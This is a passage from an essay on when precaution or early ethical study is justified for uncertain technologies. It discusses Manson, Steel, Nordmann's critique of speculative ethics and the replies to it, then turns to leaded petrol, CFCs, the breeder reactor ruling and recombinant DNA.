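All these rules need a way to decide which possibilities count. The philosopher Neil Manson showed why in 2002 by objecting to what he called the *catastrophe principle*, which requires precautions against any activity that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain, his objection resembles a famous reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The reply is that God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Since nobody can rule that out either, the bare possibility of damnation is no reason to believe or not to believe.

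Someone can imagine the precaution causing a disaster too, as with the ban on the pasture grass. If the government keeps the fungus in the freezer, locusts might cause a famine, which might lead to a war and then a nuclear exchange. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, so the catastrophe principle forbids both releasing the fungus and holding it back. Maximin doesn't favor either option if nuclear war is the worst outcome of both.

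Hansson has suggested four signs that an unproven danger deserves more weight than an idle story: the opposite story is less plausible, the activity is new, its effects may have no limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that is in balance. The fungus shows all four signs, whereas people have had locusts and famines for thousands of years. The signs are a good way to sort worries, but they don't settle how much weight each worry should get. Every new technology is new in some respect, and ecologists disagree about how far nature is in balance.

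Others require that the threat be credible. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, observes that scholars who disagree about other aspects of the principle accept that it applies only if the harm is a realistic possibility. The bioethicist David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as that it fits what people already know or resembles earlier cases. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, since people can find a threat plausible and still think it will almost certainly not happen.

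This excludes the story about nuclear war and keeps the one about bees, but Turner and Hartzell identify a difficulty. Manson's objection returns if the standard of evidence is too low, while too high a standard stops the principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was invented for. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds a similar problem in proposals to protect any AI system whose chance of being sentient passes some threshold, because the margin of error may be too wide to tell which side of the threshold a system is on. The guesses about the fungus would likewise be too imprecise to show whether the risk passes a 1 per cent threshold. A standard that names a kind of evidence works better, because the government could ask for a known biological mechanism and at least one precedent, then check whether the entomologist has supplied them.

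The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the most direct answer to Manson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat, and this requirement has two parts. *Consistency* means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means that people should choose the cheapest precaution that the version consistently supports. Steel advises choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

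Suppose the government wants to avoid any permanent worldwide disaster. If a bare possibility of disaster counts, the war story is enough to block the ban, so the standard is too low. If the government requires a known mechanism and a precedent for the whole chain of events, the bee story meets the standard and the war story doesn't, so the principle can recommend holding back. Efficiency then rules out an outright ban if the laboratory can cheaply make a strain that cannot reproduce in the wild.

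Steel's consistency requirement makes the principle usable by stopping it from incoherently forbidding every option, but what the principle recommends still depends on the target. If the target is avoiding famine, the same evidence might favour releasing the fungus, so people who disagree about what they most need to protect will still disagree about what to do. If both choices carry a well-supported risk of missing the target, no standard of evidence can decide between them until one risk turns out to be better supported.

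### Where the four rules part

The example so far assumes that the sprays work and that the fungus could spread worldwide. Suppose instead that locusts have become resistant to every spray, and that releasing the fungus would prevent a famine. If the government values this at 50 billion, the break-even chance rises to 25 per cent, far above the highest guess. Or suppose that the sprays still work, but the fungus can survive only in the climate of one island. It would then save 20 million and at worst destroy the island's bees, at a cost of 200 million, so the break-even chance is 10 per cent.

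| | Sprays work, fungus could spread worldwide | Sprays have failed, fungus could spread worldwide | Sprays work, fungus confined to an island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Depends on how the guesses are combined | Release | Release |
| Priority for the bad prognosis | Hold back | Unclear, as both prognoses are bad | Hold back |
| Maximin within Gardiner's conditions | Hold back | Does not apply | Hold back, if losing the bees is unacceptable |
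| Ruin argument | Hold back | Hold back | Does not apply |

In the original case, someone unsure which rule is right can still hold back with some confidence, because three of the rules favor holding back and the fourth doesn't clearly oppose it. The three rules agree only if the sprays work. When the sprays fail, Gardiner's second condition is no longer met, because people then care a great deal about doing better than the guaranteed minimum.

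The ruin argument still favours holding back, on the ground that humanity can recover from a famine. This assumes that losing all the bees counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues give human extinction as an example of ruin, but they also apply their rule to modified crops. Holding back is hard to accept here. If the real chance of losing the bees is 1 in 10,000, the government would be letting people starve to remove a very small risk, and the people who starve won't recover. On the island, by contrast, the ruin argument allows the decision to rest on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while maximin may forbid the release to protect the local bees.

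Taleb and colleagues also allow people to change an action so that it can no longer lead to ruin. Using a strain that dies unless farmers feed it would be such a change, and in the famine it might be acceptable under every rule. Looking for such an option is often a better use of time than arguing further about the rules, but there may not be enough time to develop one during the famine.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

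Using expected value does not avoid Manson's objection. It gives an unlikely harm less weight, but someone can offset that by imagining a larger loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 billion has an expected cost of 200,000. If the imagined loss is a million times as large and its probability a million times as small, the expected cost is still 200,000. A government that ranks disasters this way will spend its money on whichever one someone has described in the most extreme terms.

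Unlikely disasters can dominate the expected cost even if nobody invents extravagant scenarios. Suppose a loss of 1 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. Losses of 1, 10 and 100 billion then add 10, 20 and 40 million to the expected cost, and each further step adds twice as much as the one before. The total has no limit, and nearly all of it comes from the largest disasters, which people know least about. The economist Martin Weitzman derived a similar result for climate change. Fellow economist William Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted it would be overwhelmed by anxiety about remote disasters of every kind.

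The obvious remedy is to ignore any chance below some very low limit. Risk analysts call this a *de minimis* rule. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson present the puzzle of how to defend the precautionary principle without letting such a rule cancel it. The limit is also hard to set. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that if a rule has no proviso that accepts some catastrophic risk, any increase in that risk, however small, would outweigh any benefit. But it also offers proofs that a rule with either of two kinds of proviso violates a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

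Simple limits on risk can lead to bad decisions. If the government ignores every increase in risk below 1 in 100,000, it can approve a thousand of them and reach a total risk of about 1 per cent. If it caps the total at 1 per cent instead, then once it reaches the cap it must refuse a malaria cure that adds a one-in-a-billion risk, even though it could have accepted a much larger risk for a slightly better lawn product when the total was well below the cap.

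A very small probability estimate may also be less reliable than it looks. Suppose the laboratory calculates that the chance of the fungus switching to bees is one in a billion. If one such calculation in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and the true chance in those cases is 1 per cent, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the laboratory's figure. So the government shouldn't dismiss a danger merely because a model gives it a negligible probability, especially if nobody has checked the model. This reasoning doesn't strengthen the story about nuclear war, because the government has no more reason to think the freezer will cause a war than prevent one.

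Research can break such a tie, and it may cost very little. If exposing caged bees to the fungus for a month costs 50,000, even a weak suspicion can justify the trial when the possible loss is 200 billion. The trial couldn't prove that the fungus will always be safe, since a later mutation might make it harmful, but an infected bee would quickly turn a bare possibility into a credible threat.

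## The case for waiting until evidence matures

Testing a locust fungus on caged bees for a month is cheap, but running a similar trial for every imaginable danger would be expensive, and few people are qualified to judge the results. Critics of *speculative ethics*, their name for moral debate about technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible, conclude that most such debate should wait until there is something to observe. Nordmann made the best-known case for this in *If and Then*, when ethicists were turning to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and to hopes that it would give people new senses, better memories or endless lives.

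### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann objects to arguments that move from something that might be possible to a consequence that seems to need attention at once. For example, a writer might say that if engineers connect brains to machines, the machines may read people's minds, so lawyers should start protecting the privacy of thoughts. Readers then worry about privacy and forget that nobody knows how to read a thought.

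Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and uses life extension to show how it can create demands. He accepts that if doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this easily becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. Everyone then seems obliged to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann names nobody who makes exactly this accusation, though he quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing.

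Writers can make an unlikely future seem certain. In 2006 the Guardian discussed a prediction that in 30 years people would expect to live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. Nordmann complains that the article called this anything but far-fetched without consulting a brain scientist. He says it treated the fierce debate about such predictions as if it were evidence for them.

Some forecasts extrapolate from a past trend. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes had learned to spell out words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes of a 2006 workshop, their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that controlling a device by concentrating is different from communicating a thought. Scientists have tried for centuries to locate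 thoughts in the brain, and it isn't clear that they have made any progress, so there was no trend in communicating thoughts to extrapolate from.

The workshop's figures could also support almost any date for patients reaching the speed of ordinary speech, roughly 750 letters a minute. They would have reached it by about 2013 if they had kept getting 20 times faster every four years, but would have needed about six centuries if they had gained another 38 bits a minute every four years.

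The bioethicist Arthur Caplan makes radical technologies sound familiar by describing farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature. On that view, a redesigned brain would be just one more step. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier to live in for people who remain as limited as before. He thinks glasses and pacemakers do the same, and he knows of no technology that removes the limits themselves.

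### The burden of proof

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof. In a 2006 paper, they argued that much of the opposition to raising human intelligence may come from a bias towards the status quo. They suggested asking opponents whether people would be better off with less intelligence. Someone who thinks that both more and less would be worse must believe that the present level is about the best possible. If she can't say why, her view may reflect that bias.

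Nordmann thinks Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Anyone who wants society to act on global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people who won't prepare for an unknowable future to show that they aren't biased. He compares this to the creationist argument that if biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, they should accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

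The comparison is unfair to Bostrom and Ord's test, which is meant for people who have already judged that higher intelligence would be bad. We can reasonably ask them for their reasons. But the test doesn't show that anybody should spend time on the question, and Nordmann is right that someone who has no view about cognitive enhancement and would rather work on malaria owes nobody an explanation.

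Nordmann makes a similar charge about machine intelligence. Bostrom had written that assuming that human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility that someone will build it within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as inferring equal probability from uncertainty. Bostrom's claim is weaker, since two confident assumptions can be equally unjustified without the outcomes being equally likely. Still, "we can't rule it out" is a poor reason to study anything, because, as in Manson's objection, it applies to every danger anyone can imagine.

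### What to study while waiting

Nordmann describes two alternatives to speculation. One is to study what is already happening as a technology emerges, such as which projects get funded and whether researchers are making honest promises. The other is to be patient and join the debate only when a particular issue arises. Ethicists who waited for a genuine problem with nanotechnology found one when scientists began to ask whether very small particles are toxic.

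Under the lead-time condition, waiting is safe only if the first convincing cases of a problem appear at least one lead time before the threshold. A toxic powder may meet this condition because manufacturers can stop using it, even though nobody can remove it from the lungs of workers who have inhaled it. A gene drive that spread through a species within a year would almost certainly not meet it.

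Studying current projects avoids this difficulty, because the projects exist before the harm does. Nordmann even thinks it makes forecasting unnecessary. If researchers describe the body's cells as factories full of repairable machinery, we can question that description now without deciding whether the repairs will ever work. But this approach, like Liebert and Schmidt's proposal to debate a project's purpose, misses unintended harms.

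Nordmann uses global warming as an example of taking a future danger seriously. He says that publics and politicians first took care to convince themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible. The forecast did not depend on any new invention. People then looked for ways to slow the warming, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

This contrast is fair, but it shows that Nordmann does not insist on mature evidence. In 2007 most of the damage from warming was still to come, and the case for acting relied heavily on physics and models. He seems to require a credible mechanism already at work, a much lower standard. Life under water has also become a practical question since then. In 2023 Australia signed a treaty that offers residence to people from Tuvalu, a Pacific country that the rising sea may make uninhabitable.

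### Is ethical concern scarce?

Nordmann's most influential argument is that ethical concern is scarce. Nordmann and Rip (2009) applied this argument to nanotechnology in *Mind the gap revisited*. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers, but Nordmann and Rip found most of this work too futuristic.

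The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the attention taken away from other concerns. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also change a patient's mood and even personality. They also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

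Nordmann and Rip add that speculation can distort opinion for or against a technology. A philosopher who debates a promise makes it more credible, which is why the most visionary promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate. But worries about the wildest visions can also make ordinary research look suspect. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, give the example of "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world. In 2004 Drexler said fear of grey goo was interfering with research.

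Some evidence suggests that speculation attracts a lot of attention. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, an analysis of citations in bioethics, reports that none of the most prominent papers on enhancement or ecology, two of the topics it examined, addressed existing technologies. But this doesn't show that the same people would otherwise have worked on something more urgent. Exciting visions may have attracted philosophers and money that would never have gone to nanoparticles, and the growth that Nordmann and Rip describe suggests that the amount of ethical concern isn't fixed.

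Early ethical work can also be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its director, Francis Collins, imagined that by 2010 doctors would be prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. That did not happen on nearly the scale he imagined. Yet King and colleagues, critics of speculative ethics, credit the ethics programme with helping people to write suitable guidelines and laws.

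King and colleagues' best evidence of one issue displacing others comes from stem-cell research. Ethicists argued about the moral status of embryos and neglected the exploitation of women, informed consent and who owns the resulting cells. But scientists were already destroying embryos at the time, so the moral status of embryos was a current issue too, and concentrating on current issues would not have prevented the neglect.

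### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that the important question is how much value is at stake, and that asking whether an issue is speculative is a distraction. In King and colleagues' reconstruction, she reasons that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good, and that people need ethical judgement to decide which to avoid and which to pursue. Ethicists who discuss only developments that have already happened can deal with the consequences of science but can't help to guide it.

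One of Roache's examples is a child lost in a cave. Most of us would be horrified if the authorities refused to send a rescue team because it probably wouldn't find the child alive. King and colleagues reply that if children are lost in several caves and there aren't enough rescuers for all of them, the rescuers should go first to the children they are most likely to save. This is good advice when every cave holds one child, but it misses Roache's point about value. If rescuers have a 90 per cent chance of saving one child in the first cave and a 10 per cent chance of saving thirty in the second, they can expect to save 0.9 children in the first and 3 in the second.

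Roache also mentions antibiotic resistance, a danger worth preparing for even though doctors can still treat most infections. King and colleagues point out that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so concern for present patients would have led to the same research. But they concede that people who consider only current and imminent problems may fail to prepare for some serious harms, and they end up favoring current and imminent problems only provisionally.

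Their more damaging objection is that Roache gives no way to choose among endless possibilities. Ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate all of them to find those with the most at stake, and no number of ethicists could do that.

Suppose a parliament's research office has one analyst free for a year. She could study hospital software that sends some patients home too early. The problem will cost the country 100 million, and her report would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting it fixed, so the report is worth 10 million on average. Or she could study a contagious vaccine that would spread among foxes and protect them against rabies. Nobody has made one, but suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will and that it will go permanently wrong, at a cost of 100 billion. If her report has a chance *r* of preventing this, it is worth 0.01 × 100 billion × *r*, or 1,000*r* million. She should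 study the vaccine only if *r* is above 1 per cent.

So the choice depends on likelihood, stakes and whether early work would make a difference. If the vaccine is only an idea in a magazine, a report probably won't affect it, and *r* is tiny. If a laboratory is about to choose between a strain that spreads indefinitely and one that dies out after five foxes, *r* may be well above 1 per cent this year and close to zero the next. The number of people already working on the problem matters too. If twenty offices are studying the hospital software, another report is unlikely to have a 1 in 10 chance of getting it fixed.

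Roache's reply answers part of the scarcity objection. If attention is scarce, people should focus it where it does the most good, which sometimes means on a technology that doesn't exist. But her rule can't rank possibilities that nobody can assign even rough numbers to, and a writer can still make any scenario look urgent by inflating the stakes.

### Grunwald's reply

The philosopher Armin Grunwald proposed a different response in 2010 and developed it in a later book. He accepts that nobody can check a vision of the future against facts that don't exist yet, but says every vision also contains claims about the present that people can check now. Some of these are established knowledge, some extrapolations and some wishes. He concludes that speculation has a place if people clarify what it assumes, but he calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics.

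The 2006 workshop's forecast shows how this might work. An analyst could discover within an hour that it was based on two data points and gave no reason to expect one kind of growth over another. Nordmann and Rip ask for something similar when they call for "reality checks" and debate about the quality of promises, so the two sides mostly agree here.

*From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) offers another check, comparing what people say about a new technology with what they said about earlier ones. It cites a pattern known as the novelty trap, in which promoters announce a revolution, sceptics ask about new risks, and the promoters then reply that the technology is much like others people already live with. An analyst who notices both claims can ask which is true.

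Checking assumptions answers the scarcity objection better than one might expect, because it takes much less time than working out the ethics of a whole imagined society. An office can discard weak scenarios quickly and use its limited months on the rest. But the check doesn't determine how many months to give a scenario that passes, a question Roache's reply covers. A careful check doesn't guarantee the right answer either, since Nordmann checked the workshop's assumptions himself.

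Speculative conclusions also have limited practical use. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* describes speculation as groundwork that can identify research questions and clarify concepts before a technology is imminent. Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* asks whether a surgeon should have to take a perfectly safe pill that cures fatigue. The answer may be theoretically interesting, but it offers little guidance to a hospital, because real pills have side effects.

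### Nordmann's examples, two decades later

Since 2007, several of the futures that Nordmann considered incredible have had time to arrive or fail to arrive.

Communication through brain implants has come much further than he expected, and the workshop's forecast for 2020, though too early, was not unreasonable. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by imagining he was holding a pen. Two years later another Stanford volunteer, who could no longer speak intelligibly, produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, though the computer got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported about 97 per cent accuracy with another volunteer.

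Nordmann was right that engineers were not about to locate thoughts in the brain. These devices mainly detect a person's attempts to move the hand, lips and tongue, and software guesses the likely words. But he was wrong to conclude that progress towards speech could not begin until philosophers and scientists had settled what a thought is. Machine learning helped engineers make progress without answering that question. Such an implant also fits his category of glasses and pacemakers, since it helps a patient and doesn't produce a new kind of human being. Companies still don't sell brain implants to healthy people, which supports his doubts about that market.

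Machine intelligence is the example that most weakens Nordmann's argument. By 2026 commercial AI systems could write software, converse about almost any subject and solve mathematical problems that most mathematicians cannot. Researchers disagree about whether to call this human-level intelligence, but Bostrom's advice to consider the possibility was plainly good. Even so, some early proposals addressed the wrong problem. Nordmann mentions a suggestion that lawmakers change criminal codes to hold machines responsible for what they do. When the European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024, it instead made software a product, so people injured by software can claim compensation from its maker.

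Enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing, the building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, thought it might arrive in 20 to 50 years and told governments to prepare for global abundance. The first 20 years have passed, and Urbanomic's *Synthesising Complexity* observes that Drexler's machines have never appeared. Radical life extension hasn't arrived either. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, is still the longest-lived person on record, and no trial has shown that a drug slows human ageing. The Guardian's prediction has ten years left, but life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is only about 85.

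Nordmann chose these four examples to illustrate a style of argument, not to make a forecast, and they are too few to show how often incredible technologies arrive. They do show that how incredible a technology seemed in 2007 was a poor guide to whether it would arrive. A government that ignored all four would have missed machine intelligence, but preparing for all four would have meant planning for abundance and immortality, which have not arrived.

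The risk of waiting for evidence depends on how quickly a technology spreads. Only a small number of volunteers use speech implants, so researchers can find problems before the devices spread. In 2025, a Stanford team that decoded words people were only imagining also tested a mental password to keep the device from picking up private speech by accident. Waiting has worked fairly well for these implants, but it leaves much less time to find problems in software that spreads quickly. ChatGPT, a conversational AI system, reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in 2022.

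The topics Nordmann preferred have also received attention. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains nanoparticles, from food. But even this ban came before the evidence was conclusive. European food-safety experts had concluded only that they could no longer rule out that the colouring damages people's DNA.

### The breeder reactor ruling

US judges have had to decide when a technology is too speculative to assess. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a statement of the environmental effects of major actions in advance. The Atomic Energy Commission was then developing the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and argued that it did not yet need to prepare a statement for the whole programme. A group of scientists sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for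 them in *Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Com'n* (1973).

The judges faced Collingridge's dilemma seven years before he published it. They reasoned that a statement written at the start of research would consist of guesswork and generalities, while the law requires predictions but not prophecy. Once a technology is commercially feasible, however, the money already spent on it creates pressure to use it. A statement written then would be thorough and accurate but too late to influence the decision.

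The court gave four questions for finding the right moment:

- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much does anyone already know about its effects, and about the alternatives?
- How far is the programme making commitments that it can't take back, and closing off other options?
- How bad will the effects on the environment be if the technology succeeds?

The judges didn't say how to weigh the answers, but the question about irretrievable commitments differs from the others because waiting tends to make its answer worse. In another year, an agency will usually learn more about the technology's prospects and effects, but it will also sign more contracts. Commitments therefore determine how long an assessment can wait. They are also easier to observe than prospects or effects. Nobody in 1973 could tell whether breeder reactors would be cheap in thirty years,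 but the Commission could see from its budget what it was committing to them. Nordmann could accept this test, since he thinks we can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether it underlies research that somebody is already funding.

The court left the first decision about timing to the agency, which had the expertise, but noted that an agency whose job is to develop nuclear power may play down the dangers. It suggested regular reviews, perhaps every year, of whether a statement was due, and expected the agency to give reasons whenever it decided to wait. This puts a small burden on the developer, who has to explain why an assessment would be premature but doesn't have to prove that the technology is safe.

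The judges decided that a statement for the breeder programme was due. Part of their reasoning was that the investment would compel the reactor's use, but in 1983 Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee, after the government had spent more than a billion dollars. Costs had risen steeply, and uranium was too plentiful for breeding to be worth the expense. Money already spent is therefore an imperfect measure of commitment. A more useful measure is what people would lose by stopping, and nobody yet depended on Clinch River for electricity.

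### Evidence for each kind of early action

If biologists consider the contagious fox vaccine's mechanism possible, that should be enough evidence for the research office to spend an afternoon on it. Before spending a year, the office should also have a sign that the vaccine may be coming, such as a funded project, and know of a decision that its report could change. It doesn't need evidence that the vaccine is dangerous, or even that it will work, because the study is meant to find that out. If the vaccine doesn't qualify this year, the office can set a date to look again, as the court advised.

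The questions ethicists study can change as the evidence improves. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes that they begin with the promises and values behind a technology and turn to its consequences as it matures. For the vaccine, they would first ask who wants it and what those people assume about foxes, then ask what it does to badgers once there is a prototype. De Jong allows that an unlikely scenario may deserve serious attention earlier if its impact could be vast.

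Preparation costs more than a study, so the people proposing it should be able to show that the lead time is long compared with the time left, or that the preparation would be useful even if the danger never appeared. Preparing for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers, is a good example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. Nobody is known to have built one that can, and some physicists doubt that anyone will soon. But replacing encryption everywhere takes many years, and a spy can record a message today and read it when the machine arrives. The US standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

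This case has an uncertain "if", like the ones Nordmann criticises, but the "then" is a mathematical result, and engineers have good evidence about the lead time. In 2007, preparing for global abundance had no such support, because nobody could say what would happen, when preparation would have to start or what it would involve.

Restraint needs the most evidence. Its advocates should be able to describe a credible mechanism for the harm, give good evidence that the step is irreversible, and explain why a study or better preparation would not be enough and why restraint would work. Mature evidence of the harm may come too late, but evidence about commitments and lead times can mature while evidence of the harm is still weak. For example, veterinary scientists might agree that nobody could recall a contagious vaccine from wild foxes, even if they disagreed about whether it would harm the foxes.

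Broader and longer restrictions should also require stronger evidence. Suppose the laboratory has a strain ready, and a trial in a fenced colony will take two years. If vets can keep controlling rabies with their current bait, a rule against releasing the vaccine until the trial ends needs only a credible mechanism for harm and agreement that release is permanent. A permanent ban on all contagious vaccines needs much more evidence, because it would also block versions that stop spreading after a few foxes, and no single trial could show that every version is dangerous. The temporary rule should expire when the trial ends. If the foxes in the colony are healthy, anyone who wants to keep the rule will need new evidence.

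## What past cases and experiments show

A rule that expires when a trial ends is useful only if somebody runs the trial and acts on the result. In 1926 American health officials allowed leaded petrol back on sale and asked for further research, but no independent researchers did it for decades.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an employee of General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and the chapter on petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* takes its title from an old saying that lead "makes the mind give way". But nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt anyone.

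In October 1924, fumes at a New Jersey refinery killed five workers who were making the lead additive for petrol and put dozens more in hospital. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales while the surgeon general, the government's chief doctor, investigated. At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly every driver would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The surgeon general's committee, which had about seven months for its study, examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, but added that longer exposure might cause less obvious diseases and asked the government to keep studying the fuel as more people used it.

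Congress never paid for those studies. For about forty years, most research on lead and health came from the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, the manufacturer's medical adviser, who thought anyone who wanted restrictions should first show that the fuel was hurting people. In 1959 the manufacturer asked to put more lead in petrol. The Public Health Service regretted that it had never done the research the committee had recommended, but it didn't object.

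American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit. Manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. The reduction then provided much of the proof, as the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with a lot of lead in their milk teeth scored four or five points lower on intelligence tests than children with little.

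Lead leaves the blood over months and the bones over decades, but lost mental ability doesn't seem to return. In a trial published in 2001, a drug lowered the lead in toddlers' blood without improving their test scores. Governments could withdraw leaded petrol at any time, but each year they waited did permanent damage to more children. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

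Leaded petrol supports the case for assessment even more strongly than the case for precaution, whose advocates often cite it as a technology that governments should have banned at the start. A ban would have been affordable, since alcohol also prevents knocking, as Midgley knew. But no committee working for seven months could have detected a small loss of intelligence in children. An independent laboratory measuring lead in city dwellers every few years from 1926 would have cost very little and would probably have found the rise decades earlier.

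### CFCs

Governments responded much faster to the danger from CFCs, Midgley's other famous invention. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed such a loss. They based their argument on laboratory chemistry and on measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air.

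Scientists knew more about how long CFCs would damage the ozone layer than about how much damage they would do. CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the air for about a century on average, so about 60 of every 100 tonnes released in 1974 were still there in 2024. Scientists knew of no date after which action would be useless, but each year's emissions meant decades of extra chlorine in the atmosphere.

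The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The ban was cheap because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants. It exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers and did not cover refrigerators. If the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer had turned out to be wrong, the government could have lifted the ban and companies could have gone back to CFCs within a year or two.

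In the early 1980s, the danger from CFCs seemed to be shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone. It raised the estimate to about 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s, and world production began to rise again. Anyone who had decided in 1974 to wait ten years for better science would have had good reason in 1984 to be less worried.

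In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Diplomats were already negotiating limits on CFCs, and they tried not to base the treaty on the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Six months later an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole.

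The treaty therefore came slightly before the evidence was mature, but it was easy to revise. Its members must review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without every country ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. DuPont had resumed its search for substitutes in 1986, which made the tighter limits practical. If it had kept searching in the early 1980s, substitutes would probably have been ready sooner.

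The later revisions also corrected a mistake in the remedy. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut HFCs as well. The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over Antarctica in about 2066, nearly eighty years after the treaty.

The CFC case supports early action because the spray ban gained time at little expense and countries agreed to the treaty before all doubts were resolved. But it also supports critics who say that societies correct harms as they appear, since the ozone hole was a visible harm and prompted much of the later tightening of the rules. Responding after the hole appeared worked because even a large hole over Antarctica was survivable and, eventually, reversible.

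### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s stopped some of their own experiments although they had seen no harm. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and giving them DNA from animal viruses.

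The biologists feared releasing a bacterium that would spread on its own and that nobody could recall. Nobody could estimate how likely this was. The biologists knew that *E. coli* lives in people and that some viruses cause tumours in animals, but not whether a laboratory strain could survive in the human gut or whether viral DNA inside it could do any damage.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a graded system. Experiments that looked harmless could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this system into detailed guidelines in 1976. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely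 to find outside the laboratory.

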